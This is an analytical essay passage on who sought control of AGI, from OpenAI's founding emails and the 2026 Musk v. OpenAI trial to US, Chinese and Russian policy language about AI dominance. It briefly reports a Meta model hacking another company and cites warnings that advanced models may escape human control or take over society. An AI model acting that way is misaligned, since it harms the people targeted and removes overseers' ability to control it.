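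OpenAI's founding ended the hope of a single project, because there were now two. That hope may never have been realistic. Facebook had offered more money than Google for DeepMind, so other rich companies already wanted to be in the field. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but his reviewer is unconvinced and thinks Musk and Altman set it off for reasons that had little to do with China. The reviewer also suggests that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 may have harmed cooperation more than OpenAI's founding did. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after that release.

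### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record. Altman suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

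Altman's argument was a mild form of the defensive one. He wanted to keep Google from being first but did not ask for sole control himself, and his email gave no reason why Google would do worse than anyone else. His model was the Manhattan Project, which had also appealed to Hassabis, but much of the appeal of such a project is that there is only one.

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which appears in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wanted the project to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that required when it was not obvious, and he proposed Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk replied,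 "Agree on all."

Altman warned against concentrated power and, in the same message, proposed that a committee of five settle the hard cases. If the project had produced what he hoped for, those five would have been in much the same position as the small group Bostrom imagined in 2002, choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. It would be unfair to push this comparison far, because the plan was for seven to ten researchers and a spare building, and by November Altman was proposing a different board, with himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. Still, neither Altman nor Musk seems to have noticed any tension between spreading power widely and having five people decide how to spread it.

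In public, the founders argued for a multipolar world. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in a draft answer for *Wired* in March 2016 that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This is close to the opposite of Hassabis's reasoning. But that January, Sutskever had told his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the finished technology but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup."

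Founders of AI companies have been promising to distribute AGI, but it is often hard to tell whether they mean sharing its benefits or sharing control of it. These are very different, because people who receive only the benefits depend on whoever runs the system to keep providing them.

Musk made his best-known accusation against DeepMind on 22 February 2016, in an email urging Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thus treated a singleton as both a danger and a prize to keep from a competitor. The email is good evidence of his fear but unreliable about DeepMind's aims, since Musk had, according to Mallaby, tried to buy the company in 2014 and was still bitter that it had turned him down. He may have mistaken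 Hassabis's hope for a single project for a plan to rule the world, or he may have thought that a single project would lead to such rule whatever Hassabis intended.

### The quarrel of 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders believed they needed far more money than a charity could raise. In July, Sutskever listed what it would take to build safe AGI, including an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". This is one of the closest phrases in the founders' emails to describing value lock-in as an aim. Sutskever may have had only safety in mind, but whoever sets the initial conditions of AGI has a unique influence over the future.

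Nine days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. The rival to guard against was now a state, whereas two years earlier it had been a company. Brockman agreed with Musk and sketched a path from nonprofit to company to "government project", with two question marks for the date.

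The founders then had to agree on who would control the new company. In August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable condition, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk having near-full control at the start, but power over the company had to be distributed after two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and suggested that they start their own company.

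The talks resumed, and in mid-September Musk set out terms in an email. OpenAI (2024) published it in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post it wrote to defend itself against his lawsuit. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He could appoint four directors, and the other founders would have three seats. The board would then grow to twelve, or to sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". At sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he was comfortable with. He wrote that if everyone else the founders had asked to join the board was against them, the founders should probably lose.

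Musk planned for his share of the board to fall to a quarter, which someone determined to rule alone would not normally do. But he also proposed that new directors would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have kept the board from growing. Since Musk could appoint four of the first seven directors, he would have lost his majority only if his own appointees allowed it. He thought this did not matter because, in his experience, good boards hardly ever came down to a single vote. That may be true of most companies, but it might not be true of a board whose decisions about AGI could affect the whole world.

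Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. But on 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he also said he hated the job.

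Sutskever and Brockman's argument holds even if Musk had good intentions. They told him it was a bad idea to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose, when they could build one that prevented this. They also reminded him that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, a fear they said they shared. People usually apply the defensive argument only to a rival, but Sutskever and Brockman also applied it to their own side, including Musk, whose money and reputation they badly wanted.

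They also had doubts about Altman. They credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had been ready to avoid the subject. But they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from objecting sooner. They had not thought seriously about what success would mean, because it had seemed "hubristic" to do so.

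Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The exchange is clear evidence of what Sutskever and Brockman feared, but not that Musk wanted it. Sutskever and Brockman also had personal interests at stake, since they were negotiating over shares and jobs as well as the future of the world.

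In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought that only Tesla could hope to pay for a counterweight, and he left the board in February. Brockman urged OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. He wrote that it did not matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. Brockman thus rejected the extreme form of the defensive argument, because he considered a rival's victory better than a catastrophe.

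### The Charter and the light cone

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The company thus officially treated concentration of power as a danger, but the Charter does not specify how much would be undue or who would judge.

The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any project that came close to building AGI first, provided the project shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. If OpenAI did this, fewer projects would be competing, which would be closer to the single careful project that Hassabis had hoped for. But OpenAI itself would have to decide that the competitor's values were good enough, and none of the founders had so far found that kind of decision easy.

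A year later, OpenAI created a company that limited how much its investors could earn. Altman had been considering the idea since at least March 2018, when Zilis told Musk about a possible cap of 50 times the original investment. In May 2019, Altman told the journalist Connie Loizos in a public conversation that the cap was needed because OpenAI, if it succeeded, might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is everything that something leaving Earth could ever reach without travelling faster than light.

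In context, Altman was describing a danger and offering the cap as a remedy, because he went on to say that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have all that value. Quoted alone, the remark sounds like a boast from someone who wants to control AGI. The cap was only a partial remedy, since it limits what investors receive but does not settle who controls the AGI. Any value above the cap would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, and a small board would have decided what to do with it.

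In October 2022, Altman emailed his board that he wanted to give away a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public in the trial. Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing equally powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". This is an ordinary commercial tactic and very far from controlling the world, but it means that a laboratory's free releases are not in themselves evidence that it wants more competitors.

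### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and the founders had to testify about what they had wanted in 2017.

Altman told the jury on 12 May that Musk's insistence on complete control of the proposed company had made him "extremely uncomfortable" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). His co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died. Altman recalled that Musk "said something like" he hadn't thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman also claimed that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the shares, and later asked for less but always for a majority (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*,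 2026).

Founders often leave companies to their children, so Musk's remark would be ordinary if the company made cars. Control of AGI is different because it might bring power over everyone else, and inheritance would let that power outlast its first holder. However, Altman was a defendant giving the gist of a 2017 conversation. Musk's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination on Altman's honesty, citing seven former OpenAI officials who had said he was not trustworthy. Altman replied that he believed he was an honest businessman. Even if he remembered Musk's words perfectly, they suggest that Musk was improvising more than planning a dynasty, and that nobody in the room had decided who should inherit control of an AGI.

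Musk testified that he had begun to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 negotiations. He was OpenAI's largest backer at the time, and by his account he wanted a large stake in the new company because he was paying for most of the enterprise. He had given about $38 million, against an initial pledge of $1 billion.

The two accounts overlap more than the men's hostility suggests. Musk wrote in September 2017 that he wanted control only in the early days. Altman agreed that Musk had said this, but complained that he would not sign a contract to that effect. In a text message also from September 2017, Brockman described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50% to 60% of the shares, which supports the claim about a majority but not the figure of 90%. Whether Musk would have given up control remains in dispute, and no document can settle it.

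The nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May and unanimously found for OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that they decided only that Musk had sued after a three-year time limit had run out. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it was never asked whether Musk had sought an AGI dictatorship. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

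### The ring of power

Someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house a month before he testified, but nobody was hurt. PC Gamer's *'It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it'* quotes a blog post he wrote afterwards, in which he tried to explain the "Shakespearean drama" among AI companies. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The ring in *The Lord of the Rings* gives its wearer the power to dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who touches it. Altman added that the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

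Altman, who was in a position to know, said unusually directly that the idea of sole control attracts people. He treated the attraction as the danger, and his solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. In Tolkien's story, the characters who propose to use the ring responsibly are among those in the most danger from it. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power. PC Gamer asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was to make AI democratic.

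Two weeks later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described two possible futures. In one, a handful of companies use and control superintelligence, and in the other, people hold power "in a decentralized way". He preferred the second and promised that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power. He wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from AI laboratories. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) described the tone as more conciliatory and more political than the 2018 Charter's. But Altman could also imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". This exception may be sensible, because a model that helps people make pathogens should not be in everyone's hands, but a company that wanted to keep power for itself could give the same reason.

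In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They opposed concentrating power among "a few companies, governments, or individuals" and called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary. The same plan lists an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's main goals, and they expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They want this partly to make faster progress on alignment. However, a company that automates research before its competitors is also following the standard path to a decisive strategic advantage, so the international body would need to exist, and have real authority, before the automated researcher works well.

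Critics say OpenAI's praise of democracy commits it to very little. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that the company lobbied against a California safety bill and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI law. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some serious harms. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, but the lobbying is a matter of record. In early April, Fortune (2026) reported that some critics called OpenAI's policy proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, thought the company deserved credit for "putting this on paper".

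Altman's post contains a partial answer. He wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies, and that companies must work within it even though it is messy and slow. Lobbying is part of that process, and a company can oppose a particular bill without opposing all regulation. But the answer would be stronger if OpenAI had supported binding rules that it disliked, because a company's power is not limited much if it obeys only the rules it helped to soften.

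By 2026, companies were also accusing one another of wanting a small elite to rule. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told her staff that Anthropic's message rested on fear and on the belief that "a small group of elites" should be in charge of AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, denied that this was Anthropic's message and asked OpenAI's leaders to stop caricaturing a competitor. Dresser's memo was about winning business customers, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic and much better evidence that the fear of concentrated power had become useful in selling software.

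Altman made a more careful version of the argument in August, in a podcast interview described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He said he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. He also worried that AI might escape human control, and he thought fear of that outcome could lead to the first. He said people so alarmed by the risks that they "feel a need to protect the world" may be willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety. The reporter took this as a reference to Anthropic's Amodei, though Altman did not name him.

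It is a good point whoever he had in mind, because sincere fear is what makes the defensive argument persuasive. It also applies to Altman in 2015, when he thought AI was coming anyway and wanted someone other than Google to build it first. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, which anyone can download, change and run, but it still keeps its most powerful models closed, so people can use them only on its terms.

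### Zuckerberg and Wang

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued against centralisation more often than most of his competitors. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter of July 2025, he contrasted his plan to give everyone their own superintelligence with the view that superintelligence should be directed centrally to automate all valuable work. A year later he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

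Zuckerberg's fullest statement on the subject is *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay of August 2026. In it, he rejects the view that the dangers of AI make "an extreme concentration of power" the only safe course. He argues that hoping an absolute power will provide for humanity if it is enlightened enough has not worked in the past. He also argues that neither a superintelligence nor a small set of experts who control it could decide what is best for everybody, because there is no single objective answer to how people should live. This is an argument against value lock-in as well as against a singleton, and it would hold even if the experts were wise and kind.

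*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. 404 Media complained in *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* that the future it describes is "primarily good for Meta". The complaint has some force, because Zuckerberg wants Meta to supply everyone with an agent that knows their goals and works for them day and night. If a billion people relied on such agents, a company that could alter or withdraw them would have a kind of power no company has had before.

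In his essay, Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, privacy so strong that nobody else can see what an agent knows, and an auction that would give paying users the lowest possible price for computing power. These measures would spread access, and the privacy would limit what Meta could learn, but Meta would still run the auction. Open-weight models would transfer more control, because a company cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded. Meta has argued that American companies should release such models, but Mallaby considers powerful ones "ridiculously dangerous" because nobody could shut one down during an attack. Anyone who wants to distribute control as well as access has to accept some of that risk or find another way to limit it.

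Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, worries that AI, rather than a founder or government, will end up in charge. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports his view that AI will soon be able to automate all AI research. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of machines that improve themselves without constraint. He said that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he also urged the industry to build technology that empowers people instead of replacing their agency.

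Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, responded to the warning from Meta's chief AI officer by saying that elected officials should be doing everything they could to stop the laboratories from handing over control. The warning was awkward coming from Meta, which expects to spend at least $135 billion this year, largely on AI infrastructure. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) had already accused technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

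Wang rejects the first part of that charge. Before the backlash, he had criticised the industry for "lazy thinking" in believing that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. Afterwards, he repeated that "this path is not inevitable". His answer to the second part is weaker. He wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever" and gave two examples of restraint: Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg had called for most computing power to serve customers instead of self-improving AI. Both were choices by Meta's leaders, who can change their minds.

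## How governments have used the ideas

Officials seldom mention singletons or value lock-in. They talk about leadership, superiority and dominance, which can mean anything from a healthy software industry to control of the world. Their statements are easier to compare when sorted by the strength of their claims.

| What the leading state would have | What its rivals would still have |
|---|---|
| **Economic leadership:** the largest AI industry and the most influence over technical standards | Their own industries, armies and laws |
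| **Military superiority:** AI that would win it most wars | Enough force, including nuclear weapons, to make attacking them very costly |
| **Dominance over all rivals:** a lead that no state or alliance could resist | Whatever independence the leader allows, and a chance that its lead will run out |
| **Permanent control of world affairs:** a lead that nobody could ever undo | Only what the ruler chooses to give them |

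Most official language describes dominance over all rivals or something weaker. Bostrom calls such dominance a decisive strategic advantage, and a state that had it might let it lapse. Only permanent control would amount to a singleton and allow a state to lock in values for the whole world.

Even "dominance" is ambiguous, because a company can dominate the phone market without governing anyone. What a government orders and pays for is usually a better guide to its aims than the word it uses.

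### "Ruler of the world"

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin spoke to students in Yaroslavl and, by video link, to schools across Russia. He told them that AI was the future of all humankind and brought enormous opportunities as well as threats that were hard to foresee. Whoever leads in AI, he said, "will become the ruler of the world". *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the line almost nine years later.

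Putin added that it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly. He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the world, as it shares its nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had lost would have no choice but to surrender.

The forecast about drones is a claim about military superiority. "Ruler of the world" implies at least dominance over all rivals, but Putin did not suggest that the ruler could never lose his position. In the same talk, he described sole leadership both as a prize and as something nobody should have. His promise to share was also weaker than it sounds. Russia shares nuclear technology mostly by building and fuelling reactors for other countries, which then depend on Russia, and it does not share its warheads.

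Putin's remark is poor evidence of a Russian plan to rule the world. He was encouraging schoolchildren to study science and did not explain how leading in AI would give a country that power, and none of today's strongest public models comes from Russia. The remark had more effect abroad, where Elon Musk wrote on Twitter three days later that competition between nations for AI superiority would be the most likely cause of a third world war. Later that month, Musk and OpenAI's other founders were arguing over who should control AGI.

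### Advice for Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024, goes further up the scale than almost any official document. Aschenbrenner was a private citizen, but only a government could follow much of his advice. He wanted the US government to protect the AI laboratories from Chinese spies and keep the largest computing clusters in the country. He also expected the government to bring the leading laboratories into one national effort, "The Project", by 2027 or 2028.

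Aschenbrenner's argument for dominance rests partly on the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost very few soldiers. He attributes this to a technological lead of perhaps twenty or thirty years. He argues that superintelligence could compress decades of research into a few years, so a country only a year or two ahead in AI might soon have a military lead of that size. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy supports military superiority better than it supports dominance over all rivals. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence might find ways to disable even a nuclear deterrent, but the Gulf War is no evidence for that forecast.

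Aschenbrenner also discusses the most extreme form of control, and refers to value lock-in by name. He writes that past dictatorships always ended, but that a dictator with superintelligence could eliminate practically every threat that used to end them. He presents this as a horror and as his main reason why the United States must develop superintelligence first. His is the purest form of the defensive argument, because he uses lock-in both to warn about China and to argue for an American bid.

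Unlike many people who make that argument, he does not rely on his own side having the right values. He writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and that anyone who held such power would find it very hard not to use it. He hopes the American constitution would keep many values alive. He also proposes that the United States, once clearly ahead, offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. These are real differences from a plan for permanent control, but the United States would no longer need China's agreement when it made the offer, and China would have to trust it for as long as the lead lasted.

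Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its 2024 annual report. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give the work its highest priority rating for supplies. The commission defined AGI partly as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence.

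The recommendation is hard to place on the scale because the commission did not explain what the United States would do with the system, but a call to acquire it first implies an aim of at least military superiority. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report contained very little evidence that China was doing so. The original Manhattan Project had a similar weakness, since its scientists feared a bomb that Germany was not close to building. But they worked in secret, so their project could not frighten Germany into trying harder, whereas the commission published its proposal where China could read it.

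### From "dominance" to "super intelligence"

The Trump administration made "dominance" an official aim. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later programme describes a January 2025 order as meant to "enhance America's global AI dominance". In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan begins by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and quotes Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

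America's AI Action Plan aims mostly at economic leadership and partly at military superiority, although its word "unchallenged" sounds, out of context, like a description of a singleton. Its roughly ninety recommendations concern permits for data centres, electricity, exports, standards, government purchasing and the security of models. The plan predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, but the United States won the race to the Moon without gaining any power to tell the Soviet Union what to do.

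In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order places the country in a "decisive race", and Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) describes the mission as an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commission had asked for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the mission's purpose was to use AI for research in fields such as biotechnology, manufacturing and quantum science.

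By September 2026, the dispute in Washington was more about who should restrain the American laboratories than about China. On 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators full access to their work. Two days later, Trump replied on his social network, Truth Social, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, also quotes him on the stakes: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

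That second sentence could go almost anywhere on the scale, because Trump did not say what the winner would gain. He added that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead, which is a claim to indefinite leadership.

Trump's sentence about guardrails concerns power inside the United States. It makes one official the only check on a technology that he also wants his country to win with. *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026) compares the role Trump gives himself to a priest who alone may deal with a higher power on everyone else's behalf. Steven Cash, a former CIA officer, warns against taking this literally, and he misstates the president's new term for AI as "superior intelligence". His comparison is a guess about what Trump imagines. Trump's words by themselves support the narrower conclusion that he prefers his own discretion to rules.

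This preference matters in practice because a president already has considerable power over AI companies. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the same month Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and boasted of his administration's criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He mentioned Amodei by name. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had delayed the release of its Mythos model. A safety rule would apply to every company, including those the president likes, and a court could review how he applied it. If he uses his discretion instead, a company's best protection is to stay on good terms with him. This arrangement would suit a government that wanted to direct AGI through private laboratories, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. It would not be permanent,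 though, because the constitution limits a president to two elected terms.

### The speech at the United Nations

Eight days later, on 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". According to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), he mocked people who think AI will kill everyone, saying they were the same people who had warned about global warming. He also announced that his government would now call AI "super intelligence".

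Trump's objection resembles a standard warning about singletons, that a single world authority would be too powerful to resist. But nobody at the meeting had proposed anything close to that, and the rules they did propose would be a treaty. More than twenty countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, preferred cooperation to competing or slowing down.

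In the same speech, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to a Fox News account cited in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). So he rejected shared limits on the technology while describing it as a contest with one winner. Someone who fears a world authority has good reason to want many independent powers, but they would need a way to stop the winner of such a contest from becoming that authority. Trump offered no way to do this, beyond expecting the United States to win.

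Borenstein reports that other governments wanted to make sure the race between the United States and China did not leave them behind. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that China had not signed the call for binding measures either. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, complained that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had turned the issue into a science-fiction film with his talk of killer robots and that Trump had turned it into a "nonissue". Hoffmann thought the useful debate was over which mechanisms actually provide control.

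### A change of name

Trump signed the White House's order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September after meeting with technology executives. The executives signed a separate accord the same day, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. On 8 October, Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY".

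The order matters to anyone trying to work out what the American government wants. Bostrom and most people in the field reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but federal agencies must now use the term for AI in general in public statements, websites and reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported the day after the signing that the order gave the president's science adviser sixty days to draft a legal definition. Unless that definition distinguishes the two meanings, the government could use the term for either a chatbot that helps with homework or a machine that could overpower every army.

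The main heading of the government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, reads "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." By Bostrom's definition, this would announce a bid for something that might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, but the site's initiatives include a competition for schoolchildren and a training programme for teachers. The site also repeats the Action Plan's forecast, with the name of the technology changed, that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the rewards. The claim is still mostly about economic leadership, though it now uses a term that used to refer to the most advanced AI.

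In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that the change is more than a new name, and that Trump has entered a dispute between people who expect superintelligence to bring abundance and people who expect it to end in disaster. The wording does touch on that dispute, but the policies themselves are largely unchanged.

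In October, Trump took a less extreme position than in his September post. He announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Then, at a campaign rally in Arizona, he accepted that the technology might in some cases be too "super" and that the government would have to watch those cases, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026). He had already signed an order in June that expanded federal oversight of advanced AI and asked developers for a month's access to new models before release. An earlier draft had asked for ninety days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). By the autumn, then, he accepted national oversight by his own officials but rejected oversight by anyone else.

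### China's plan and its proposals

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, six weeks before Putin's talk. The plan worried Musk, who forwarded an article about it to OpenAI's other founders. Under the plan, China's AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, and some of its technology was to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, China was to become a major world centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year.

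Most of this concerns economic leadership. The plan also describes AI as a strategic technology, a new focus of international competition and a means of protecting national security, and it asks for closer exchange between civilian and military research. Its aims therefore extend to military superiority, or at least to avoiding American military superiority. It sets no target for AGI and does not claim that the leading country will rule others. In a passage that foreign readers seldom quote, the State Council wanted China to take part in the global governance of AI and to study shared problems such as robots escaping human control.

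Since then, China has presented itself as the defender of shared governance. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which every country would have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. On 26 July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. He warned that AI could otherwise become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

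On paper, these proposals are the opposite of a bid for a singleton. They are also what one would expect from the country in second place, since American export controls keep the best chips out of China and a rule against exclusive groups would undermine those controls. A state can sincerely oppose someone else's dominance and still want its own later, as Putin's two remarks about leadership and monopoly suggest. China's response to the September call for binding safety measures is a better test of its intentions than its own initiatives are, because those measures would have constrained China as well. China did not support the call, but this does not prove that it wants dominance, since a government may also stay out of an agreement because its main rival has.

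In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger humanity's survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language about existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet.

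An essay in *Qiushi* carries more weight than a newspaper column but less than a leadership decision. If the leadership believes the essay, China has less reason to race. But officials who now take an intelligence explosion seriously may also conclude that they can't let the United States go through one alone. So the essay is good evidence that the idea has reached the Party, but we can't infer much from it about what the Party will do.

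### Whether China is racing for AGI

American officials and executives often treat a Chinese race to AGI as an established fact. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He accepts that the two countries compete hard over chips, models and markets, but doubts that China's government is racing to build an AGI or superintelligence that would give it decisive power over the United States. He argues that claims about such a race go well beyond the evidence, and that repeating them may help to start one.

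The policies of China's government mostly support him. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The target is for intelligent devices and agents to be in use across more than 70% of the relevant areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A state that expected one machine to determine the world's future within a few years would probably care less about how many hospitals used AI. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgement about China in October 2026.

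The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long described AGI as his goal, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, named superintelligence as the eventual aim. The Chinese government has great influence over both firms, so it could turn their work into a national project fairly quickly. The government's restraint may be due more to a shortage of chips than to a lack of interest, in which case it would end when the shortage did. A government that intended to seize a decisive lead would also have good reason not to publish its plan.

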